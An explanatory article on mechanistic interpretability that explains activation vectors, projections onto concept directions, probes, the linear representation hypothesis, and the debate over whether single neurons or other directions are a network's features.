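# Features as projections of activation vectors onto concept directions

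## Neurons, activation vectors and projections

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by computing many intermediate lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers study these lists to work out what information they carry about the input, such as that the photograph shows a dog or that the sentence is in French. They usually call one such piece of information a "feature", but they use the word in several senses. In one sense, a feature is a single number that a researcher computes by projecting a whole list onto a direction that separates examples of a concept from non-examples.

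### Layers, neurons and activation vectors

A network consists of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the numbers that earlier layers produced. In the simplest design, a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results, and passes each sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. According to Northeastern's *Week 2*, a university tutorial on the internals of language models, the weights start out random, and a training algorithm adjusts them over millions of steps to shrink the gap between the network's output and the right answer. Nobody assigns a role to any particular number inside the network, so the numbers need interpreting.

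An activation vector is the list of numbers that one layer produces for one input. *FastCAV* (2025), a paper on finding concepts in image models, splits the network f after a chosen layer into g, the part up to and including that layer, and h, the part after it, so that f(x) = h(g(x)). The activation vector for the input x is g(x), which is the only input to the later layers.

A neuron is one coordinate of an activation vector. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) defines a neuron in a language model broadly, as the output of a single dimension of any component of the network. By this definition, a layer of BERT base, an early language model, has 768 neurons, and an attention head, a smaller component inside the layer, has 64. A neuron's value for a given input is its activation. It has no unit, and a value of 3 means little until it is compared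 with the neuron's values for other inputs.

The number of activation vectors an input produces depends on the kind of network. An image classifier assigns a label such as "Labrador retriever" to a picture. Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply the same set of detectors to every patch of the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) represents a layer of such a network as a cube of numbers. Two axes give the position in the image, the third gives the detector (or "channel"), and each cell holds one activation. A column through the cube at one position is an activation vector for one patch. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) uses vectors of this kind, with perhaps 512 numbers each, from the image classifier InceptionV1. The network evaluates each detector hundreds of times per image, once for each overlapping patch.

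Researchers often want one vector for the whole image. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) flattens the cube, which means writing all its cells in one long row. A layer with 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels then gives a vector of 100,352 numbers. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022) includes the option of averaging each channel over all positions. This leaves 512 numbers, which record how much of something the image contains but not where it is.

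A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one activation vector per token at every layer. Each vector usually contains 768 to 12,288 numbers, according to the tutorial from Northeastern. To study a property of a whole sentence, researchers may average the vectors over the words, as Sajjad and colleagues note, or use the vector of one token.

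### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the layers do not replace the activation vector. They add to it. The model first converts each token into a starting vector, the embedding. Each layer then adds two vectors of the same length: one from an attention module, which combines information from different tokens, and one from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. The running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it out in full. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the residual stream of a token after layer ℓ is

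h(ℓ) = h(0) + [attention(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]

where h(0) is the embedding.

In a toy model whose vectors have three numbers, the embedding of a token might be (1, 0, 1). The first layer's attention module adds (2, 0, 0), which makes (3, 0, 1). The MLP takes that sum as input and adds (0, 1, 1). After one layer, the token's activation vector in the residual stream is (3, 1, 2).

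*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on the website of Columbia University's computer science department, explains why the sum doesn't make the whole model linear. Each later term depends on the earlier ones through nonlinear functions. Changing the embedding above from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 0, 1) would give the attention module and the MLP different inputs. They would in general add different vectors, so the result need not be (4, 1, 2). The sum describes exactly how a given activation vector came about for a given input, but it can't be used to predict how the later terms change when an earlier one does.

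Transformers also process images. Karayalçin et al. (2026) explain in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* that a vision transformer splits the picture into fixed-size patches and treats each patch as a token, with one extra token that gathers information about the whole picture. The residual stream works the same way in these models.

### Directions, dot products and projections

An activation vector with three numbers marks a point in three-dimensional space, and one with 768 numbers marks a point in 768-dimensional space. Nobody can picture the larger space, but the same formulas apply to both. Researchers call the space that contains a layer's activation vectors the layer's activation space.

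A direction in this space is an arrow from the origin for which only the orientation matters. The standard way to write a direction is as a vector of length 1, called a unit vector. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, so (3, 0, 4) has length √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5. Dividing each coordinate by 5 gives the unit vector (0.6, 0, 0.8), which points the same way.

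The dot product of two vectors is what one gets by multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. When one of the two is a unit vector, the dot product is the projection of the other onto that direction. For the activation vector a = (3, 1, 2) and the unit vector u = (0.6, 0, 0.8),

a · u = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.8 + 0 + 1.6 = 3.4.

Geometrically, 3.4 is how far a extends along u. A vector that extends the opposite way has a negative projection, and one at right angles to u has a projection of zero. By convention, u has unit length so that researchers can compare projections onto different directions. Replacing u with (3, 0, 4), which points the same way but is five times as long, would give a dot product of 17 but would rank inputs in the same order.

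A projection reduces a vector of three activations, or 768, to one number, so different vectors can have the same projection. The vector (3, −7, 2) also projects to 3.4 because u gives the second neuron no weight. So does (5, 1, 0.5), because its higher first activation makes up for its lower third. The projection leaves out the part of a equal to a − 3.4u = (0.96, 1, −0.72), which is perpendicular to u.

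Projections onto a direction also add when vectors are added. In the toy model above, the projection onto u is 1.4 for the embedding (1, 0, 1), 1.2 for the attention output (2, 0, 0) and 0.8 for the MLP output (0, 1, 1), so the projection of their sum is 3.4. For any direction in the residual stream, a researcher can therefore split the projection of an activation vector into each component's contribution.

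The network itself also computes dot products. In a plain layer, each neuron first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which is the dot product of the incoming activation vector with the neuron's weights. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) model how later layers use information in this way. If a layer encodes "yellow", there is a readout vector r whose dot product with the activation vector approximately recovers how yellow the input is. They add that the recovery is noisy when the direction for "yellow" overlaps with the directions for other things.

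### A neuron as a direction

Reading the value of a single neuron is also a projection. The value of neuron 1 in a = (3, 1, 2) is 3, and the projection of a onto (1, 0, 0) is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 0 = 3. Each neuron corresponds to an axis of the activation space, given by the unit vector with a 1 in that neuron's position and zeros elsewhere. The direction u instead combines neurons 1 and 3.

The axes matter to the computation in layers where a ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. The ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), but applying it along rotated axes can give a different result. Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees gives about (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). In the residual stream, according to Barez and colleagues, no operation singles out the axes. If we rotated every vector there and built the reverse rotation into the weights that take these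 vectors as input, the model would produce the same outputs from different coordinates.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a set of axes that the computation singles out a privileged basis. They reserve the word "neuron" for such axes, so in their usage the residual stream has coordinates but no neurons. Sajjad and colleagues use the word for a coordinate of any component. This difference in vocabulary explains why one author will speak of the 768 neurons of a BERT layer where another would object to the word. It does not affect projections, because rotating a and u together leaves their dot product at 3.4.

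### Cosine similarity

Researchers often report cosine similarity instead of the projection, and the two are easy to confuse. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors. Since u has length 1, this means dividing the projection by the length of a, which is √(9 + 1 + 4) = √14, or about 3.74. The cosine similarity is therefore 3.4 / 3.74, or about 0.91.

Cosine similarity always lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the angle between the two vectors. Doubling a to (6, 2, 4) doubles the projection to 6.8 but leaves the cosine similarity at 0.91. The short vector (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) has the same cosine similarity, but its projection is only 0.34. The projection therefore depends on both the activation vector's length and its angle to the direction. Which measure is more useful depends on whether the length carries information. Some methods combine the two. To generate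 images that illustrate a direction, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* multiplies the dot product by a power of the cosine similarity, which gives the angle more weight.

### Classifiers and held-out data

A threshold turns a projection into a yes-or-no answer. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of its input numbers and answers "yes" if the sum reaches the threshold and "no" otherwise. With u as the weights and a threshold of 3, the vector (3, 1, 2) is a "yes" at 3.4 and (1, 1, 1) is a "no" at 1.4. The points whose projection is exactly 3 form a flat boundary at right angles to u, so the weights set a direction and the threshold sets where the boundary lies along it. Some classifiers, such as those in *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024), pass the sum through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and set the threshold at 0.5. The sigmoid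 equals 0.5 at zero, so this is the same as checking whether the sum is at least zero.

An algorithm sets the classifier's weights and threshold using labelled examples called training data. The researcher keeps other labelled examples, called held-out data, out of the fitting and uses them only to check the result. The check matters because a layer may have thousands of neurons, and a classifier with that many weights can fit a few hundred training examples perfectly by relying on patterns that occur in them by chance. Researchers call a classifier a probe when its inputs are activation vectors. Training a probe doesn't change the network.

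### Four senses of "feature"

Researchers use the word "feature" in four ways. Some mean any attribute of the input that a person can measure or label, whether or not the network encodes it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give "is written in French" as an example of such a property of data. Others mean a single neuron, and Sajjad and colleagues list "features" among the names for neurons in the literature. In the third usage, a feature is the projection of an activation vector onto a concept direction, a unit vector that a researcher fits from examples and non-examples of a concept chosen in advance. In the fourth, an algorithm finds directions without labels, and a researcher then tries to work out what each one stands for. One such algorithm is the sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a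 large set.

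## The view that a feature is any measured attribute

In statistics and machine learning, a feature is a measured attribute of an item. In a table with one row per house, each column, such as floor area or year of construction, is a feature. People choose and record these attributes before they fit a model, so a feature exists whether or not the model uses it.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) formally define a feature as any function that assigns a real number to each input. For example, a function might score every photograph for how furry its subject looks. The definition doesn't require that people can see or name what the function measures. In one experiment, they altered each training photograph very slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. The new labels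 look wrong to a person, but a second classifier trained on the relabelled photographs did well on the original, unaltered test photographs. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that people can't see but that also correlate with the classes in ordinary photographs. Under this definition, those patterns are features just as furriness is.

Interpretability researchers often use "feature" in a similar way. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) apply the word to any concept or relation in an input that researchers try to measure in a network's activations, or to change by altering those activations. A curve in a photograph and the positive sentiment of a film review are both features in this sense. Elhage and colleagues considered restricting the word to properties that people understand, but they wanted to include properties that people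 don't understand as well. For example, AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet recognised.

### Vehicle and content

A researcher who calls a curve a feature may also call the neuron that responds to curves a feature. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) say this conflates the vehicle of a representation with its content, which philosophers distinguish. The vehicle is the internal thing that carries the information, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space. The content is what the information is about, such as a curve or positive sentiment.

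The phrase "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" makes this confusion easy. Lee and colleagues recount that researchers found a feature of that name in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, and pushed the model towards writing about the bridge by increasing the feature's activation. The feature they increased is the vehicle, and its content is the actual bridge in San Francisco, which has no activation.

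This distinction also separates two research questions. The first is which contents a network represents, such as whether a language model represents causes in the world or only the statistics of words, or whether it represents anything about its user. The second is which vehicles it uses. Williams and colleagues give the example of finding the vehicle that encodes the language of an input. Researchers can make progress on the first question without knowing anything about the second. If a model reliably answers French questions in French and German questions in German, it must carry information about the language somewhere, even if nobody has found where.

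Most of the competing definitions of "feature" in interpretability refer to vehicles. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists four: individual neurons, linear directions, directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, and the components of a circuit, which is a part of the network that accounts for some behaviour. All four are internal units that a researcher can alter. The paper contrasts them with the usage in causal representation learning, a neighbouring field that tries to recover the hidden factors that produced the data. For a photograph, such a factor might be the position of the lamp that lit the scene, which is outside the network and does not depend on it.

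Joshi and colleagues define a feature as any subspace of a layer's representation space, meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin. They treat whether a subspace means anything as a separate question that needs its own evidence. A plane chosen at random is a feature by their definition, much as an arbitrary function of the input is a feature for Ilyas and colleagues.

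Contents and attributes are similar, but an attribute may have no vehicle. A content always has one, because it is what some internal component represents.

### Functions of the input and functions of the activation vector

In the broad sense, a feature is any attribute of the input x that a researcher chooses to measure, written as a function f(x). An activation-based feature has the form g(h(x)), where h(x) is the activation vector that a chosen layer produces for x, so it depends on the input only through that vector. In the linear case, g projects the activation vector onto a unit direction u, and the feature is u · h(x).

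Two inputs with the same activation vector must have the same value of any activation-based feature, but they can have different values of a broad feature.

Take a toy network whose inputs are images of three pixels, and whose first layer has two neurons. Neuron 1 adds up the first two pixels, and neuron 2 copies the third. The images (4, 1, 2) and (1, 4, 2) then both give the activation vector (5, 2). Several attributes of these images fare differently:

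- "The first pixel is brighter than the second" is true of one image and false of the other. No function g can recover it from (5, 2), because g would have to return two answers for one vector.
- Total brightness is 7 for both images. It is the sum of the two activations, which is the projection onto the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) multiplied by a constant.
- The brightness of the first two pixels together, multiplied by the brightness of the third, is 10 for both. A function g can compute it from the activation vector, but no projection gives the right value for every image, since a projection only adds weighted activations and never multiplies them together.

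The camera that took a photograph is a more realistic case. It is a legitimate attribute, since the photographer knows it and the image file often records it, but an image classifier receives only the pixels. If two people with different cameras each take a picture with the lens cap on, and both pictures come out perfectly black, the network computes the same activation vector for both, so every activation-based feature is also the same. In ordinary photographs, a camera may leave faint traces in the pixels, and a network might in principle detect them. But these traces have no obvious use in telling dog breeds apart, so a network trained for that task may encode nothing about the camera in its layers.

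The formal condition is too easy to satisfy with real photographs. A layer with thousands of neurons will hardly ever produce the same activation vector for two different photographs. For any collection of photographs with distinct vectors, some function g therefore gives the right camera every time, even if g is only a lookup table from vectors to cameras. We would learn nothing about the network from such a table. For "the network encodes this attribute" to be a useful claim, researchers have to limit g to simple functions, such as projections with a threshold, and check it on held-out data.

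### The linear representation hypothesis

Much of the research on directions starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent attributes of the input as directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and the activation vector is a weighted sum of these directions, with each weight giving the strength of one feature. They stress that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. For example, recognizing a dog from the pixels of a photograph takes many layers of nonlinear computation, and the hypothesis concerns only how a layer represents the result.

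Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that researchers use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for several different claims. One is that changing an attribute shifts the activation vector by a constant amount, so that the same shift leads from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman". Another is that a weighted sum of the activations recovers the attribute. A third is that the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions. All of these claims need an attribute specified in advance. For example, researchers must decide which words are male and which are female before they can check whether one shift turns male words into female ones.

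The strongest reason for keeping the broad sense is that defining "feature" as "direction in activation space" makes the claim "networks represent features as directions" impossible to test. The claim then amounts to "networks represent directions as directions", which is true of every network, including one with random weights.

Published statements of the hypothesis switch between the two readings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), Bereska and Gavves first state it as "Features are directions in activation space", which reads like a definition. They then explain that networks often represent high-level features as linear directions, a claim that could be false. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Beckmann and Queloz describe features as directions that differentiate inputs, but also write of a direction "corresponding to" a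 feature such as furriness. Only the second description leaves open whether furriness has a direction.

A looser form of the problem affects the hypothesis even when nobody defines features as directions. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith distinguishes a weak version, on which some features are directions, from a strong version, on which all of them are. Lee and colleagues observe that no counterexample can refute the weak version. For example, researchers have found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes more than one direction. A defender of the weak version can answer that the day of the week is not one of the features the hypothesis covers.

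Lee and colleagues therefore propose a definition that fixes everything in advance: the network, the layer, the attribute, and the distribution of inputs for the check. The attribute is a function y(x) of the input, and it comes with a measure of error and a tolerance ε. The network represents the attribute linearly at that layer if there are weights W and a constant b such that

average error of W h(x) + b as an estimate of y(x) ≤ ε.

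For a yes-or-no attribute, the error might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so a tolerance of 0.05 requires 95% accuracy. In the earlier terms, y(x) is a feature in the broad sense, W h(x) + b is an activation-based one, and the definition concerns how closely they agree. We can find out where the network encodes the attribute by repeating the check at each layer with y fixed, and learn something about how it is encoded by allowing more flexible functions in place of the weighted sum. Lee and colleagues require an intervention on the activations to establish the separate claim that later layers use the information.

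A check of this kind can fail. Lee and colleagues describe a study of the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B in which Merullo and colleagues (2025) looked for linear maps from the activation vector of a subject, such as a country, to that of a related object, such as its capital. They found such maps for relations whose members often occur together in the training text, including country and capital, but not for rarer pairings such as company and chief executive. The failure to find a map for "chief executive of" counts as a negative result only because the phrase has a meaning that doesn't depend on the network's activations.

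The choice of attribute can also change whether a representation appears linear. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Nanda and colleagues (2023) on a model trained on records of Othello, a board game with black and white pieces. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were right only 62 to 75% of the time, which looks like evidence against a linear representation of the board. Probes for whether a piece was "mine" or "yours", which depends on whose turn it is, reached 99% accuracy at one of the middle layers. Elhage and colleagues also write that whether a representation is linear depends on what one considers the features to be.

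One might object that replacing black and white with mine and yours is the same move as saying that the days of the week were never meant to count. A defender of the broad sense could reply that the cases differ because anyone who knows the rules can work out whose piece is whose from the record of the game, without looking at the activations, so the new attribute could have failed its test.

However, the same familiar name can refer to different attributes. Lee and colleagues compare two studies of "gender". One examined whether a direction turns masculine nouns such as "king" into feminine ones such as "queen", while the other examined gender bias in whole sentences, such as one about asking a nurse a question. Finding that the first attribute is represented linearly would not be evidence that the second is too.

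### The cost of the broad sense

A list of attributes contains no information about any network, and it has no natural end. There are 1,024 ways to label ten photographs yes or no, and each is an attribute under the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, including the great majority that follow no pattern. On this view, it makes no sense to ask how many features a network has.

Elhage and colleagues reject the definition for a related reason. To them, "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" are not, although all four are functions of the input. They want "feature" to mean a basic abstraction that forms reliably across different models, and the broad definition doesn't distinguish these abstractions from other functions. Other researchers go further and reserve the word for the primitives of the network's algorithm.

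A strong correlation between an attribute and the network's output also doesn't make the attribute part of how the network works. Suppose one camera took every wolf photograph in a collection and another took every dog photograph. The choice of camera then predicts the output of a good wolf-and-dog classifier almost perfectly, whether or not the classifier responds to any trace of the camera in the pixels. To explain how the classifier reaches its answer, a researcher has to look for a vehicle, meaning something inside the network that carries the information.

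The drawback of this view is partly a matter of vocabulary. Someone who uses "feature" for the attribute can still say "the direction that represents the feature" when talking about the network. But they can't treat finding an attribute in the data as a discovery about the network.

### Projections as measurements

The activation-based sense also fits within the broad sense, because a projection measures the network's state while it processes an input. Mapping the input x to the activation vector h(x), and then to the number u · h(x), gives a function from inputs to real numbers, which is all that Ilyas and colleagues require of a feature. In their framework, the features that a deep classifier uses are the activations of its second-to-last layer, which the last layer combines in a weighted sum.

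A researcher can add the projection to a table of photographs as another column, next to the camera and the date, and analyse it in the same way. Ilyas and colleagues measure how useful a feature is by rescaling it to have mean 0 and variance 1, multiplying it by a label of +1 or −1, and averaging over the inputs. Suppose two photographs of dogs, labelled +1, have projections of 3.4 and 2.4, and two photographs without dogs, labelled −1, have projections of 1.4 and 0.4. The rescaled projections are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so the usefulness is (1.34 + 0.45 + 0.45 + 1.34) / 4, or about 0.89. The calculation would be the same for a column that a person filled in by hand.

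Unlike the other columns, such as camera and date, the new column depends on a particular network and layer, so retraining the network may change every number in it. The network encodes this attribute linearly by construction, so testing the linear representation hypothesis on it would again be circular. The test needs a second column, such as "shows a dog", that somebody filled in without using the network.

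Agreement between the two columns does not determine what the projection measures. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a representation about cats, rather than about dogs or cat-shaped things. In a collection where everything cat-shaped is a cat, the columns for "cat" and "cat-shaped" are identical, so the projection agrees equally well with both.

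## The view that a feature is a single neuron

On this view, a network's features are its neurons, and a researcher finds them by working out what each neuron responds to. Each neuron's axis is a direction in activation space, so the view means that these axes are the meaningful directions.

### The case for neurons

In a layer with a ReLU, the axes form a privileged basis because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. This favors putting one piece of information in one neuron. Suppose a layer computes a number for how furry an animal looks, which is negative when there is no fur. If one neuron holds the number, the ReLU turns "no fur" into zero and changes nothing else. If ten neurons each hold a share of it along with other information, the ReLU cuts off each neuron at zero separately, which can distort the number for fur and the other information. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse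 in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that this kind of architecture encourages features to line up with the axes. Experiments are still needed to find out whether they do.

Using neurons as features also requires no labels or further fitting once the network is trained, so two teams studying the same network work with the same features. A concept direction, by contrast, depends on the examples chosen to find it, and a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activation vectors only approximately, leaving an error that is hard to interpret.

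Some neurons track things that people recognise. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers in 2015 and 2016 found neurons for quotation marks, brackets, line length and negation in recurrent networks, which read a text one step at a time. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports many interpretable neurons in image classifiers and image generators.

### The sentiment neuron

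A well-known example comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, in which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network solely to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then trained a linear classifier on the network's activation vectors, which had 4,096 numbers each, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The classifier was trained with a penalty that favours using few neurons. When they inspected how much each neuron contributed, they found one that tracked sentiment by itself.

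A threshold on this one neuron correctly classified the sentiment of 92.30% of IMDB film reviews. A classifier using all 4,096 neurons did only 0.58 percentage points better, at 92.88%. The neuron also affected the text the network generated. When Radford and colleagues fixed its value at 1, the network wrote positive reviews. When they fixed it at −1, the reviews were negative, although some still contained a cheerful sentence.

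This is about the strongest evidence there is for a single-neuron feature, but it concerns one attribute in a network trained only on reviews, where sentiment is probably among the most useful things to track. It also qualifies the claim that neurons need no labels. The network learned the neuron without labels, but Radford and colleagues used labelled reviews to identify it among the 4,096.

### Which coordinates of a transformer count

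In a transformer, the argument from the ReLU applies only inside the MLP. The MLP takes a token's vector from the residual stream and multiplies it by weights to get a longer list of numbers. It then applies a nonlinear function to each entry and multiplies the result by a second set of weights to get a vector of the original length. In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, the longer list has 14,336 entries per layer. Arora and colleagues call these entries the MLP activations and the shorter vector added to the residual stream the MLP output.

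In a transformer, the view that features are neurons is only plausible if "neuron" means an entry in the vector of MLP activations. These activations have a privileged basis, but the MLP output and the residual stream do not. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation, and that vector generally has nonzero entries in many coordinates. Training does not favor any set of axes in the residual stream, because the weights can undo any rotation of it. They can't undo any rotation of the MLP activations, because the model applies a nonlinear function between the two sets of MLP weights.

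### Neurons against other directions

Three studies between 2013 and 2018 compared single neurons with other directions in activation space. All three used image classifiers that are now outdated, mainly AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues compared the held-out images that most activated a given neuron with those whose activation vectors had the highest projection onto a random direction. In a network that reads handwritten digits, one neuron picked out digits with a diagonal straight stroke, and one random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. The images for random directions seemed to have as much in common as the images for neurons, both for digits and for photographs in AlexNet. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information lies in the space of activations as a whole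 and not in individual neurons, but they judged the images by eye and gave no score.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored how well each neuron matched a labeled concept. They assembled photographs with labels for 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel, and treated each channel of a convolutional layer as a neuron. For each neuron, they compared the places where its activation was in its top 0.5% with the places where people had marked a concept. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. A neuron counted as a detector if the score exceeded 0.04. This is a low threshold, since two regions of 100 pixels each pass if they share 8 pixels (8/192 ≈ 0.042).

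They then applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaces the axes with 256 random directions at right angles to each other. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. A rotation destroys no information, because the next layer could undo it, so the drop must come from the choice of axes. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop for both networks it tested.

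Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, compare these two findings and note the later argument that a privileged basis depends on the architecture. But both studies used AlexNet, so architecture can hardly be the whole explanation. The studies differed more in their criteria. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the images with the highest projections, which may resemble each other for almost any direction because their activation vectors all lie at the same edge of the distribution. Bau and colleagues tested whether a direction matches something people have a word for, and a random direction can fail that test even if it picks out similar images. Their test is better evidence, but it shows only that neurons match such concepts better than random directions do. A direction fitted to a concept might match it better than either.

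Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, made that comparison with the same labelled photographs. For each concept, they found AlexNet's best single channel in a layer, trained a weighted combination of all the channels in that layer, and compared the two on held-out images. For 85 to 90% of concepts, depending on the layer, the combination was at least as good as the single channel at recognising whether the concept was present. It was at least as good at marking where the concept was for 91.6% of concepts in the first convolutional layer, falling to 75.7% in the fifth.

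These percentages are less decisive than they look, because a single channel is a combination in which every other weight is zero, so a well-trained combination should never do worse. Most of the exceptions seem to come from overfitting: of the 133 concepts for which the combination did worse at recognition in the fifth layer, 103 had at most 20 positive training examples. The size of the gain is more informative. In networks trained on labelled photographs, combinations improved on single channels by a factor of two to four. When Fong and Vedaldi retrained the classifier on only the channels with the largest weights, recognition in the fifth layer stopped improving at about 50 channels for most kinds of concept, and at about 15 for scenes such as "street". The sentiment neuron therefore looks unusual, since adding the other 4,095 neurons improved on it by only half a percentage point.

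### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A neuron may also respond to more than one concept. Fong and Vedaldi found a channel that responded to sheep, cows and horses, apparently because it detected the torsos of farm animals. Other neurons have no such sensible description. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) generated images that strongly activate a given neuron, and one neuron's image blended a yellow dog with a bathtub. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) uses the usual name for this, polysemanticity, and counts it among the main reasons for preferring directions to neurons. If a polysemantic neuron like this one is active, we can't tell from its value alone whether the picture shows a dog or a bathtub.

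The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Fong and Vedaldi point out that a layer usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts in a complex scene. AlexNet's last convolutional layer, for example, has 256 channels.

Two neurons are enough to show how this could work for three features. Suppose a dog in the photograph adds (1, 0) to the activation vector, a car adds (0, 1) and a bathtub adds (1, 1). Neuron 1 then responds to dogs and bathtubs, and neuron 2 to cars and bathtubs. Three neurons in the next layer can still tell the features apart, where n₁ and n₂ are the values of the first two:

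| Photograph shows | n₁ | n₂ | Dog: ReLU(n₁ − n₂) | Car: ReLU(n₂ − n₁) | Bathtub: ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bathtub | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without the ReLU, a dog would produce a value of −1 for "car", which would interfere with later layers. The last row shows a drawback of this arrangement. A dog and a car together produce the same activation vector as a bathtub, so the network detects a bathtub and misses both. This mistake is rare if dogs and cars rarely appear together, and the arrangement lets the network represent a third feature. Accordingly, Elhage and colleagues found superposition in small networks when the features were sparse, meaning that each one was absent from most inputs. Larger layers have room for many more features. A space with n dimensions has at most n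 directions at right angles to each other, but, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note, it can hold exponentially many that are nearly at right angles.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. If a dog adds (0.71, 0.71) and a car adds (0.71, −0.71), neuron 1 responds equally to both, although there are only two features for two neurons. The feature directions are at right angles but don't line up with the neuron axes. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, credit a rival explanation to Cammarata (2026). He proposes that much apparent polysemanticity arises when a neuron repeatedly generalises from one pattern to a related one, so that patterns that seem unrelated are connected by the steps between them. In his example, a neuron for the letters "iy" extends to "diy" and from there to "do it yourself",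 which doesn't contain the original letters.

### Circuits with few neurons

Arora and colleagues present evidence that neurons can be useful units for analyzing language models, contrary to a common belief. They gave Llama 3.1 8B phrases such as "The parents" and measured how much higher it scored "are" than "is" as the next word. They estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to this difference, kept the neurons with the largest contributions, and set all the others to their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the difference almost completely, and setting only those 200 to their averages nearly removed it. The same number of sparse autoencoder directions did no better.

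Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to a noisier method of estimating contributions and partly to the choice of coordinates. Previous studies had used the coordinates of the MLP output, which has no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect those coordinates to work well. Switching to the MLP activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Some of the earlier evidence against neurons in language models was therefore evidence against the output coordinates. However, the main test covers only four sentence patterns of subject-verb agreement.

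In a second experiment, the model answered 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Arora and colleagues rescaled the activation of one neuron in layer 23, and in most cases this alone could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas. Few of the neurons involved are this easy to interpret. For the Dallas question, the method returned 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

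Shilov and colleagues searched the same family of models for groups of neurons without choosing a task first. They recorded which neurons mattered most for each of ten million prompts, grouped neurons that repeatedly appeared together, and tested the groups on new prompts. A group passed if removing it substantially changed the model's prediction, but removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers did not. Groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Many of the groups handle common phrases or suppress a particular word. The results on the other 90% of prompts are inconclusive, because the search may have missed groups that exist.

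One group consists of six neurons in six layers that promote words beginning with a vowel when the previous word is "an". The model gave its top choice an average probability of 0.57 on such prompts, and removing the six neurons changed that probability by 0.42 on average. Removing the roughly 86,000 other neurons in those layers, except four that matter for a large share of all prompts, changed the probability by only 0.08.

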